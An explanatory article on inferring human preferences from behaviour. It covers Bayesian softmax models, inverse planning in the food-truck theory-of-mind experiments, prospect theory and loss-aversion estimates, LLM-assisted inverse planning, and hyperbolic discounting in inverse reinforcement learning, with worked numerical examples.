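# Modelling human preferences with Bayesian inference and cognitive psychology, and detecting when autonomous systems diverge from them

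## Preferences, probability and bias

Preference inference is the task of working out what people want from what they do and say. Economists have long needed it to predict demand, and psychologists study how people infer each other's preferences in everyday life. Engineers now need it too, because film recommenders, household robots and travel-booking chatbots act on people's behalf, and nobody can write down in advance everything a person would like them to do. The usual approach is probabilistic. The engineer specifies how a person with certain wants would tend to behave, observes the person's behaviour, and calculates which wants would best explain it. The engineer can then check the machine by comparing what it does with what the person seems to want.

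Behaviour is awkward evidence of what people prefer, though. A man might order tea every morning out of habit and politely tell the waiter he doesn't mind either way, but decide he would rather have coffee if he thought about it for a minute. *Preference* here means what a person would rank higher on their own considered view, so this man prefers coffee. Economists use the word more loosely, to cover both revealed preferences, which they infer from choices, and stated preferences, which they get by asking. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace the habit of inferring wants directly from choices to rational choice theory, which assumes that people act to satisfy their preferences as far as they can. They find much the same assumption across machine learning, and they doubt that people always have a settled preference, since people often construct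 one when the question comes up.

### One cup of tea

Suppose an observer knows that a customer likes either tea one unit more than coffee or coffee one unit more than tea, and gives the two hypotheses even odds. The customer orders tea. To apply Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the order if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled numbers are the posterior, the probabilities of the hypotheses given the evidence.

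To apply the rule, the observer needs to know how likely a tea lover is to order tea. The answer is not 1, because people slip, get bored or misread the menu. The most common assumption in machine learning is the softmax choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

Here U(c) is the value of option c to the person, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably they choose better options. They choose at random when β = 0 and almost always take the best option when β is large.

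With β at 1, a tea lover orders tea with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and a coffee lover orders it with probability 0.27. One order of tea therefore raises the probability that the customer is a tea lover from 0.5 to 0.73, and a second raises it to 0.88. A coffee on the third morning lowers it back to 0.73, because under these assumptions the probability depends only on how many more teas than coffees the customer has ordered. If β were 3, a single order of tea would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.95. If β were 0, both kinds of customer would order tea half the time, and the observer would learn nothing from any number of orders.

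β and U enter the formula only as a product. Doubling every value and halving β leaves all the probabilities as they were, so no number of orders can distinguish a strong taste carelessly pursued from a mild taste carefully pursued. The observer has to fix one of them by assumption.

The rule goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whose choice axiom requires that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. This requirement is questionable. Suppose a customer likes tea and coffee equally and orders each half the time. If the café adds a second, identical brand of tea, the rule gives each of the three drinks a third, so coffee's share falls from a half to a third even though the customer likes coffee as much as before. Engineers mostly accept this because the rule is easy to compute and has respectable derivations. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount,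 it is the maximum-entropy distribution (roughly, the one that assumes least) that fits certain constraints from observed behaviour, and it also describes an agent that must spend energy finding out which option is best. Researchers have since applied the rule well beyond actions, for instance to the answers people give when asked which of two things is better.

### Running a planner backwards

A human model is an assumed link between a person's preferences and their observable choices, and softmax choice is a simple one. Most behaviour calls for a richer model, because people make plans and act on beliefs that may be false. A customer who asks for coffee may want coffee, or may want tea and believe that it has run out. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish two uses of a theory of human decisions. A forward model predicts actions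 from beliefs and desires. An inverse model infers beliefs and desires from actions, as a waiter does when he guesses that the customer wants tea and tells them it is available. Inverse planning derives the inverse model from the forward one. The observer models how an agent would plan under each combination of belief and desire, calculates how probable that combination makes the observed action, and applies Bayes' rule.

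Engineers call the version that recovers a reward function inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number and formally represents an agent's objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a machine learns by trial and error how to collect the most reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) set out the reverse problem of inferring the reward function from known behaviour. One difficulty they identified is that a reward function that gives every outcome zero makes any behaviour optimal. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir (2007) put the problem in Bayesian form. Their method returns a posterior over many reward functions rather than a single one. It uses the softmax rule for the likelihood, replacing U(c) with the total reward an agent can expect after an action.

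A reward function also lets an engineer quantify a machine's mistakes. Regret is the difference in value, under a given reward function, between the best action and the one an agent takes. A robot that brings coffee to the tea lover incurs a regret of one unit. After one order of tea, when the tea hypothesis has a probability of 0.73, the robot's expected regret is 0.73 if it brings coffee and 0.27 if it brings tea. Regret can therefore measure divergence, the gap between what an agent's actions achieve or aim at and what the person it serves prefers. This measure is only as good as the reward function used to calculate it. If the robot's estimate of that function is wrong, its calculated regret can be zero every morning even though it brings the wrong drink.

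### Errors with a direction

In a softmax model, errors are random, and for any β above zero a person still chooses the option they value most more often than any other. But people often err in a consistent direction, and psychologists have documented these biases for half a century.

According to Ho and Griffiths, early theories of choice assumed that people maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's decisions violate the axioms behind that assumption. People rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that work well enough most of the time but produce cognitive biases, which are systematic, predictable departures from choosing what best serves one's own preferences. In framing effects, the description of an option changes the choice, so a patient may accept an operation when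 told it has a 90 per cent survival rate but refuse it when told it has a 10 per cent death rate. In anchoring, people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, which is why shops leave the old price legible under the new one. Other biases concern time, such as hyperbolic discounting, a disproportionately strong preference for whatever is available now. Herbert Simon had argued earlier, in his account of bounded rationality, that people lack the time and computing power to optimise and instead "satisfice", taking the first option that is good enough.

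The café example shows how a directed error can lead an observer to infer the wrong preference. Suppose the waiter brings tea unless the customer speaks up, and that this default adds two units to tea's pull without changing how much anybody likes the taste. A coffee lover now ends up with tea 73 per cent of the time, so over ten mornings they might have tea seven times and coffee three times. An observer who uses the plain softmax rule sees a surplus of four teas and assigns a probability of 0.98 to the hypothesis that the customer prefers tea. An observer whose human model includes the default assigns 0.97 to coffee, because a tea lover would have taken coffee only about one morning in twenty under that default, and this customer took it three times in ten. The plain observer's model is misspecified, which means that the true process lies outside the set of models that the inference considers.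 Observing more mornings would typically make that observer surer of the wrong answer.

### Prospect theory

The obvious remedy is to write the biases into the human model, and for decisions under risk Kahneman and Tversky supplied the formulas. Their prospect theory, of 1979 with a revision in 1992, replaces the value of an outcome z with a value relative to a reference point z₀, usually what the person has now or expects to get. Let x stand for the gain or loss measured from that point, z − z₀. Its subjective value, as Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, define it, is then:

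$$v(x) = x^{\alpha} \ \text{ for a gain}, \qquad v(x) = -\lambda\,|x|^{\alpha} \ \text{ for a loss}$$

An exponent α below 1 gives diminishing sensitivity. With α at 0.88, a gain twice as large feels only 1.84 times as good. A λ above 1 gives loss aversion, which means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size.

With the classic values of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ, winning 100 has a value of 100 to the power 0.88, or +57.5, and losing 100 has a value of −2.25 times that, or −129.5. An even chance of either therefore has an average value of −36, so the bet feels about as bad as a certain loss of 23, even though its expected payoff is zero. The prize would have to rise to about 251 for the person to be indifferent to the bet. Liu and colleagues use a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 100. It is worth 60 on average, yet most people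 would give it up for far less, about 30 according to the classic values.

These sums leave out the last part of the theory, probability weighting. People treat small probabilities as larger than they are and near-certainties as smaller. A common formula for the weight of a probability p is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where γ = 1 leaves probabilities alone. At γ = 0.7, a 1 per cent chance counts like 3.8 per cent and a 99 per cent chance like 95, which helps to explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. For an observer, all this slots into the softmax rule: as Ho and Griffiths note, the weighted sum of subjective values takes the place of expected utility in the exponent. The substitution matters when somebody keeps refusing an even bet to win 200 or lose 100. If the observer scores the bet by its average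 payoff, no β makes refusal the likelier choice, and the observer ends up inferring that the person does not care for money.

The classic estimate of λ, 2.25, came from 25 graduate students (Healthcare Economist, 2024). *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.820 to 2.102, which is a far better basis for a default. However, an earlier meta-analysis of 17 studies of gain-loss lotteries, also cited by Healthcare Economist, gave 1.31. *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* (Arioli, Cattaneo and Canessa, 2026) accepts a value of around 2 but cites a dissenting re-analysis, *Loss aversion is not robust* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2025). If α stays at 0.88, the prize that offsets a possible loss of 100 is about 214 with a λ of 1.955 and about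 136 with a λ of 1.31.

The other parameters are no more stable. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) gathered 812 estimates from 166 papers. The averages support the general shape of the theory, with an exponent for gains of about 0.67 (more sharply curved than the classic 0.88) and a sensitivity to probability of 0.68, where 1 would mean no distortion. But results differed enormously between studies, and the best predictor of the result was the measurement method. Spektor, Kellen and colleagues (2024) set out to explain other studies, in which loss aversion disappeared or even reversed depending on the context of the choice. Both findings should worry anyone who wants to copy a constant from the literature into a human model.

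### Is loss aversion a mistake?

Even if the constants were secure, an engineer would still have to decide whether to serve a person's loss aversion or correct for it. This is already a practical question, because Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, note that the trading platform Robinhood lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them. When they had language models choose between gambles and sure sums, the λ that best fitted each model's choices lay between 0.88 and 1.59, mostly well below the human average of 1.955. An agent with a λ near 1 would accept an even bet to win 150 or lose 100, but an owner with the average human λ would refuse it.

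Whether the agent has diverged from its owner depends on what the owner would say after thinking about it. Someone who takes that bet a hundred times has about a 97 per cent chance of coming out ahead, and an owner who sees this calculation may well decide that refusing the bets one at a time was a mistake. Another owner may see it and still not want the sleepless nights, in which case the refusal expresses a preference. Both owners made the same choices, so the choices alone don't show whether a refusal was a mistake or a preference.

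There is better evidence that the distortion in probability weighting is often an error. Imai and colleagues describe an experiment by Oprea (2024) that removed the risk from the problems but kept their complexity. People showed the same insensitivity, even though there was no risk for them to have attitudes about. When Oprea and Vieider (2024) gave people samples from gambles that had already been fully described to them, the insensitivity went away, although the samples added no new information. Both results suggest that people were struggling with the arithmetic.

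Resource rationality is a general theory built on that idea. It holds that people maximise expected utility given the effort of computation and the limits of their minds, so a bias can be the sensible result of not thinking longer than a decision deserves. In anchoring, for example, people adjust an estimate away from a starting number until further adjustment isn't worth the effort. The theory appeals to engineers because it might apply more widely than a catalogue of biases. A catalogue may predict well in the situations where psychologists found the biases, but Ho and Griffiths point out that it is hard to know which heuristic will dominate in a new situation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that any catalogue will miss biases nobody has discovered yet. Resource rationality might cover both cases. The risk is that modellers must choose the penalty for mental effort, and with enough freedom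 in that choice they can make almost any behaviour look reasonable.

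## The food-truck experiments on reading desires from movement

A student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) serve his campus, but the university has only two parking spots for them, so at least one truck is missing each day. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

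People who watch an animation of this walk tend to conclude that he wanted Mexican food. He passed the Korean truck, so he presumably hoped for something better, and he turned away from the Lebanese truck, so he wasn't hoping for Lebanese. They rank his tastes as Mexican, Korean, Lebanese, although no Mexican truck appears, and think he probably expected to find one round the corner. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues built a program that draws the same conclusions by inverse planning, and compared it with human observers on dozens of such walks. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had already used the method to infer the goals of figures moving through mazes, but they assumed that each figure could see its whole maze and so had no false beliefs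 about it.

### Seeing, believing and planning

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to explain behaviour by mental states, and Baker and colleagues call their model a Bayesian theory of mind. The model centres on a simulated student, represented formally as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that acts step by step on incomplete information.

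The program works out which region is visible from each position on the map, so the simulated student can't see the far spot until he rounds the corner. He starts with a probability for each thing the spot might hold (the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing) and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule when he sees more. Eating at each truck has a certain value to him, and each step subtracts a small fixed amount. Before every move, he uses his current beliefs to estimate the net value each possible move will bring him, then chooses among the moves by the softmax rule.

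An observer has to work back from the walk. For a single action A, the calculation is

$$\Pr(B,D,P,S \mid A) \propto \Pr(A \mid B_1,D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid P,B_0)\,\Pr(P \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0,D,S)$$

where D stands for the student's desires (the values he puts on the trucks), S for the true situation, P for what he sees, B₀ and B₁ for his beliefs before and after he sees it, and B for both beliefs together. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The observer takes one combination of desires, starting beliefs and situation with its prior probability, then asks what the student would see in that situation, what he would come to believe, and how likely he would then be to act as he did. The program does this for a whole grid of desires and starting beliefs, all roughly equally probable at the outset, and carries the calculation through every step of the walk.

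### Lunch with two trucks

Suppose the student has only two possible favourites, the Korean truck and the Mexican truck. His favourite is worth 10 to him and the other is worth 5. The Korean truck is in front of him, and he thinks there is an even chance that the Mexican truck is round the corner. Looking there takes 2 off the value of whichever truck he chooses.

If Mexican is his favourite, looking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 − 2, or 5.5, against 5 for eating Korean at once. With β at 1, he looks with probability 0.62. If Korean is his favourite, he ends up at the Korean truck whatever he finds, so looking is worth 10 − 2, or 8, against 10 for eating at once, and he looks with probability 0.12. An observer who starts with even odds and sees him look should give Mexican a probability of 0.62/(0.62 + 0.12), or 0.84.

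If the student finds the far spot empty, he goes back to the Korean truck whichever truck he prefers, so the probability stays at 0.84. If he sees the Mexican truck there and takes the same path back anyway, the probability falls to 0.03 (ignoring the effort of the return walk).

So far the observer has known how likely the student thought the Mexican truck was. Now suppose the observer knows only that the student put its chance at either 0.9 or 0.1, and the observer finds both equally plausible. There are four combinations to consider.

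| Favourite | His estimate that the Mexican truck is there | Probability that he looks | Posterior after he looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Mexican | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Korean | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Korean | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

When the observer sees him look, the probability that Mexican food is his favourite now rises to 0.82, and the probability that he expected to find the truck rises from 0.5 to 0.78. The two conclusions depend on each other. If a friend then mentions that the student can't stand Mexican food, the observer no longer has a reason to think he expected the truck, and that probability drops back to 0.5. Baker and colleagues call this joint inference. They claim only that people's conclusions about beliefs and desires are linked in this way, not that people work through every combination in their heads.

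### Seventy-three walks

In the first experiment, 16 people from a volunteer pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology watched short animations of a coloured triangle moving around a grid. The buildings, the trucks present, the starting point and the path varied between animations. After each animation, participants rated on seven-point scales how much the triangle liked each truck and what it had initially believed was in the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the model's estimates across 73 scenarios.

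They also tested three simpler models. The first assumes that the student always knows where the trucks are. In the two-truck example, he would know that there was no Mexican truck, so loving Mexican food would give him no more reason to look than loving Korean food, and seeing him look would leave the odds even. The second assumes that walking takes no effort. A Korean lover would then look half the time, and seeing the student look would raise the probability that he loves Mexican food only to 0.65. The third leaves out mental states and predicts the ratings from motion cues, such as whether the triangle moves towards a truck, using ten weights fitted to the participants' answers.

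The table gives each model's correlation with the average human judgement, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each figure is the median over many random splits of the scenarios, with the model fitted on one part and tested on the other. The last column is for the second experiment.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| No false beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
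| No costs | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs or costs from the model ruins its predictions of belief, as expected, but also worsens its predictions of desire. This is good evidence for joint inference of beliefs and desires, because a model that gets the student's beliefs wrong then gets his desires wrong too.

The motion-cue model is a greater challenge to the theory because it did as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77 against 0.78). It is therefore unclear whether people need a model of the student's mind to judge beliefs in these scenes. Baker and colleagues reply that the cue model's predictions fall mostly into two clumps with little variation within each, while people's ratings are more graded. The cue model also did worst of all on desires. Still, the belief ratings alone give little reason to prefer the full model.

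The 0.91 correlation for desires is also less impressive than it looks, because it mostly reflects differences between types of scenario. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and comes back", and people's desire ratings barely changed within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's estimates for individual scenarios had a correlation of only 0.07 with the ratings, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Belief ratings did vary with the exact layout of the buildings, and the model captured some of that variation, with a corresponding correlation of 0.28.

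### Finding the carts by watching the customer

In the second experiment, which reversed the task, Baker and colleagues told 176 people recruited online that the student liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, but hid the three carts from them. The student could see a cart once it came into his line of sight, and the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. Participants had to judge from his path how likely each of the six possible arrangements of the carts was.

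In one scenario he sees the north spot, walks on until he can see the west spot, then returns north and eats there. He left the north cart at first, so it wasn't an open Afghan cart. He came back without checking the east, so he must have learned that the east had no better meal. Both the participants and the model inferred the arrangement that fits, with a Burmese cart in the north, a closed Afghan cart in the west and a Colombian cart in the east.

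Over 19 paths, the full model reached the 0.91 shown in the table, while the cue model reached 0.61 with 48 newly fitted weights. This is stronger evidence than the desire ratings in the first experiment, because the same model of a student worked for a question that Baker and colleagues had not designed it to answer, while the motion cues did poorly even with new weights.

### A triangle has no favourite lunch

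All these correlations measure how closely the model agrees with human observers. The experimenters made the paths by combining layouts and routes rather than recording real students, so the triangle had no actual desires for the model to get right or wrong. Similarly, the fitted value of β, 2.5 in the first experiment, describes how much carelessness observers seem to allow for in a walker, not how careless walkers are.

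Agreement with human judgments is the right measure for psychology, since the theory concerns how people read each other. A machine that has to serve someone also needs to infer what that person actually wants, which observers can get wrong. Suppose a student avoids the Korean truck because he owes its owner money. Every bystander may conclude that he prefers Mexican food, and a model that predicts their judgments perfectly will give the same answer. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model whose estimates were always half as extreme as the human ratings could still score a perfect 1.

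Baker and colleagues acknowledge that observers' inferences about other people can be wrong. They suggest that people may plan well when walking to food, because the task is old and familiar, in which case the observers' inferences would often be true. But they also think observers may assume good planning in areas where people plan badly. They argue that the famous demonstrations of irrational choice surprise us precisely because we expect others to be rational.

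We can learn little about that possibility from their choice of scenarios. The design produced 78 valid walks, but Baker and colleagues excluded five from the analysis as inconsistent with a rational walker. The exclusion makes sense for a test of how people interpret sensible behaviour. But it also means that the reported fit covers only behaviour the theory can explain, whereas a household robot would have to handle its owner's odd behaviour too.

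In the model, the student also looks round corners only to find lunch, because he has no separate desire to find things out. If he were merely curious about the far spot, the model would infer that he loves Mexican food. Baker and colleagues leave explicit information-seeking goals to future work. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends the hidden causes to include the relationship between two people who share food. Participants interpreted a riskier way of sharing as a sign of intimacy, but a weaker one if the characters badly wanted the food or if the safer way took more effort. The study uses the same logic as the food-truck experiments, and human judgement is still the standard of comparison.

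### Language models that build the student

The food-truck program relied on a list of three trucks and a handful of parking arrangements that researchers had written into it. Few real situations come with such a list, and exact planning under uncertainty soon becomes too slow as the list grows. Much of the work since 2025 therefore uses a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, for parts of the task.

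Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, rewrote the food-truck story with restaurants. A diner passes a Chinese restaurant, goes far enough to see that a Japanese one is closed, and returns to the Chinese one. The language model GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the diner's tastes and estimated how likely each move would be under each hypothesis. Their method then applied Bayes' rule using ordinary arithmetic, and gave 48.4 per cent of the posterior to the intended ranking (Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican). GPT-4o gave that ranking 1.2 per cent when asked for the posterior directly, and 11.9 per cent when told to reason step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner turned back anyway, the combined method correctly gave the ranking only 0.3 per cent.

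Doing the arithmetic outside the language model helped small models most. In a second study, Gelpí and colleagues tested seven language models on ten routes and compared the results with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. With the full method, all seven models' results correlated significantly with the ideal observer's, and the correlation reached 0.94 with GPT-4o. When the language models had to calculate the posterior themselves, only the three strongest kept a significant correlation. The researchers had no human ratings for this task. They inferred that the method would match people because an ideal observer had matched people on the earlier food-truck task.

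They also tried a case with known preferences, in which a language model played an office worker called Alice. She chose what to eat on four occasions, but illness, location or what was on offer meant that she got something she really liked only once. The method put 37.1 per cent of its posterior on two of her true preferences, for Thai and Indian food. GPT-4o alone put 4.7 per cent on them and 62.2 per cent on her liking plain or comforting food. The test uses a single invented character, but it checks whether the method can tell a taste from a lack of options, which is what matters for preference inference.

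The original animations provide a more direct comparison. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model that handles both text and images, the instructions and pictures that participants had seen. Gemini wrote a program describing the campus, the possible actions and what the student might want or believe, and a separate Bayesian engine did the inference. The engine's inferences correlated with the human ratings at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, reached 0.52 and 0.45 when reasoning on its own.

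These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 2017 figures of 0.78 and 0.91, because Ying and colleagues used all 78 walks, including the five that Baker and colleagues had set aside. Within Ying and colleagues' own study, when Gemini kept the program it had written but had to work out the answers itself, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19, about the same as with no program. Gemini evidently couldn't draw the inference from a correct description of the scene alone.

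The hybrid system's advantage over o3 was smaller in a set of maze games with keys and locked doors, where the two performed about equally under most rules. o3 fell behind, at 0.52 against 0.75, when a sentence in the instructions allowed players to reuse keys. All of these comparisons involve language models from 2025 or earlier, so a current model working alone might close more of the gap. The hybrid also needed substantial help from Ying and colleagues, who had to spell out the possible actions and the size of the grid, have the images read one cell at a time, and resample until the generated program ran.

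Ying and colleagues still fixed the general form of the agent in advance. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets the language model propose which mental states to include, then adds more, or looks further back in time, if the answer remains uncertain. It scores each candidate model by the certainty of its answer, minus a penalty for every extra mental state. The penalty keeps the models small, but the score rewards certainty, and a misspecified model can still give a very certain answer. A system that left out the student's debt to the Korean truck's owner might settle on Mexican food as the student's preference and stop expanding the model.

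*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the approach to a robot that builds something with a person who sees the target from a different side. A language model generates the actions expected for each target the person might have in mind, and the robot updates its beliefs by comparing these actions with what the person does.

### False beliefs remain difficult

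Tests in simulated households can score answers as right or wrong instead of comparing them with observers' ratings. In one benchmark, MMToM-QA, the task is to infer what a person wants or believes as they search a flat for objects. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, had language models of up to 405 billion parameters estimate how probable each of the person's actions was under competing hypotheses. Without special training, accuracy rose only from 65.2 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter model to 69.4 per cent with one fifty times larger. They then trained a small model on 1,000 simulated household videos and adjusted the large model's predictions by the change that training had made to the small model's. This raised accuracy to 81.3 per cent, compared with 93.0 per cent for people.

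Gelpí and colleagues tested their method on the benchmark's questions about goals, using text alone. It answered 67.5 per cent correctly, compared with 34.0 per cent for GPT-4 unaided and 74.0 per cent for people. It did worse when the person in the scene held a false belief, like the student who walks round the corner for a truck that isn't there. On those questions it scored 46.6 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent for people.

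The same difficulty appears in networks that learn from examples to infer beliefs and desires. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated pedestrians who headed for 24 destinations and might wrongly believe that some were closed. Since the simulator assigned these beliefs and desires, the researchers knew them exactly. Their network estimates a pedestrian's desires from past trips, estimates beliefs by comparing those trips with recent ones, and then predicts the destination from both estimates and the current path. If someone who always went to one café has lately stopped going, the network can treat the change as a sign that they think it has closed.

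Halfway along a path, the network predicted the right destination 36.3 per cent of the time, compared with 34.8 per cent for Bayesian inverse planning given a rough model of how the pedestrians move. With the whole path visible, inverse planning rose to 93.1 per cent and the network only to 55.6 per cent, so learned habits are useful early on but don't replace an accurate model of how people walk. When Doering and colleagues replaced the estimated desires with those of somebody looking for food, the predicted destinations shifted towards food, as they should.

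The network was worse at inferring beliefs. It classified 76.1 per cent of them correctly, but that figure is easy to reach because most destinations were believed to be open. For false beliefs, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 33.3 per cent. Removing the belief component changed the accuracy of the predicted destinations by less than one percentage point.

Training the network also required the true beliefs and desires of every simulated pedestrian, and nobody has such labels for real people. *MindZero* (2026) aims to learn without them. In one of its tests, a figure in a grid world picks up a coloured block and moves it towards another, and the system must work out from part of the path which two blocks the figure means to join. In other tests, the system must infer a person's goal quickly enough to help with it.

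## The diner who gives in to the donut shop

The student in the food-truck experiments could be wrong about where the trucks were, but he made a sensible plan from what he believed and kept to it. Many people abandon such plans. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a diner called Alice who takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, comes to a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Her behaviour doesn't fit a plan to eat at the café, which she never reached, or a plan to get a donut, because the same chain had a branch closer to her starting point.

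Under the plain softmax rule, the only explanation for such a walk is random error. Evans and colleagues also allow that Alice may have preferred the café but given in to temptation. Their program infers a diner's preferences and biases together from the same few walks.

### Why the donut wins at the door

Economists and psychologists often model temptation with hyperbolic discounting. A person who discounts this way multiplies the value of an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. With k at 1, the first step of delay halves a meal's value, but moving the meal from three steps away to four reduces its remaining value by only a fifth.

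Suppose a donut is worth 10 to the diner, a meal at the café is worth 15, and the café is one step beyond the donut shop.

| Steps to the donut shop | Discounted value of the donut | Discounted value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 |

Three steps from the donut shop, the diner wants to go to the café. At the shop's door she wants the donut, although the food hasn't changed and she has learned nothing new. Evans and colleagues give an example of the same reversal with money, in which a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

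Exponential discounting, the usual assumption in machine learning, multiplies value by the same factor for every step of delay. If the factor is 0.8, the café is worth 12 at the donut shop's door and the donut is worth 10, and the café stays ahead by the same ratio at any distance. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that only exponential discounting rules out preference reversals.

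### Seeing the temptation coming

A hyperbolic discounter's behavior also depends on whether she expects her preferences to reverse. Alice is a naive planner and assumes that at the donut shop's door she will weigh the options as she does now. Beth has similar tastes but is a sophisticated planner, so she correctly predicts her future choices, including the ones she would rather not make.

Suppose Alice and Beth both start four steps from the donut shop. A detour to the café avoids the shop but adds one step. From the starting point, the donut has a discounted value of 2, the café by the short route 2.5, and the café by the detour 2.14. Alice sets off for the café by the short route but ends up with a donut. Beth knows that she too would end up with a donut on the short route, so she compares 2 with 2.14 and takes the detour. Alice's lunch has a regret of 5, measured in undiscounted value.

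In the model, the two women differ in a single assumption. The value of taking action a in situation s, imagined from d steps beforehand, is

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

where s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and 𝔼 averages over what might happen. Alice predicts a′ as if she would still be looking at it from d + 1 steps away. Beth predicts it with the delay set to zero, as it will be when she actually has to choose.

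Even with foresight, Beth can't always get to the café. If there is no detour, she goes straight to the nearest donut shop, unless the café is worth so much to her that she can count on walking past the donuts. Skalse and Abate give a similar example in which joining a gym is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once she is at the gym, though, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive planner therefore joins but doesn't exercise, and a sophisticated one never joins. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute planner, who joins and exercises because she sticks to the preferences she had at the start.

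### Inferring the taste and the weakness together

The program doesn't know in advance whether it is watching an Alice, a Beth or someone who is merely careless. It calculates a posterior over all the unknowns at once:

$$P(U,b,Y,k,\beta \mid A) \propto P(A \mid U,b,Y,k,\beta)\,P(U)\,P(b)\,P(Y)\,P(k)\,P(\beta)$$

Here A is the observed sequence of actions, U the value of each restaurant to the diner, and b the diner's beliefs about which restaurants are open. Y is the type of planner, which can be non-discounting, naive or sophisticated. The discount rate k and the rationality parameter β are as before. Each unknown has a uniform prior within set limits. The program does the calculation over a grid of combinations, as the food-truck program did.

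Alice's walk shows how the unknowns constrain each other. Suppose the nearest donut shop is two steps from her starting point, the one where she ate is three steps away, and the café is four. Suppose also that a donut is worth 10, k is 1, and there is no noise. Alice headed for the café instead of the nearest donut shop, so the café's discounted value at the start, a fifth of its full value, must be more than 10/3. The café is therefore worth more than 16.7. She gave in at the door of the other donut shop, so half of the café's value must be less than 10, and the café is worth less than 20. If k is 2, the range is 18 to 30. If k is 0.5 or less, no value fits, and the observer has to explain her choices by noise or a false belief.

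With the full model, Evans and colleagues found that either Alice is very careless, or she is naive and prefers the café to the donut shop, but not strongly enough to have resisted the donuts.

Their most striking case is a diner who eats at the donut shop on two visits out of three, and on the other takes a long way round to the café, as Beth did. The program gives a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that the diner prefers the café, even though counting visits would suggest a preference for donuts. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A donut lover eats donuts with probability 0.9 on each of the two donut visits, but has only a 0.02 chance of wandering the long way to the café. A café lover who is prone to temptation gives in half the time, and takes the long way round with probability 0.1. The donut visits favour the donut lover by a factor of 3.2 and the detour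 favours the café lover by a factor of 5, so the posterior probability that the diner prefers the café is 0.61.

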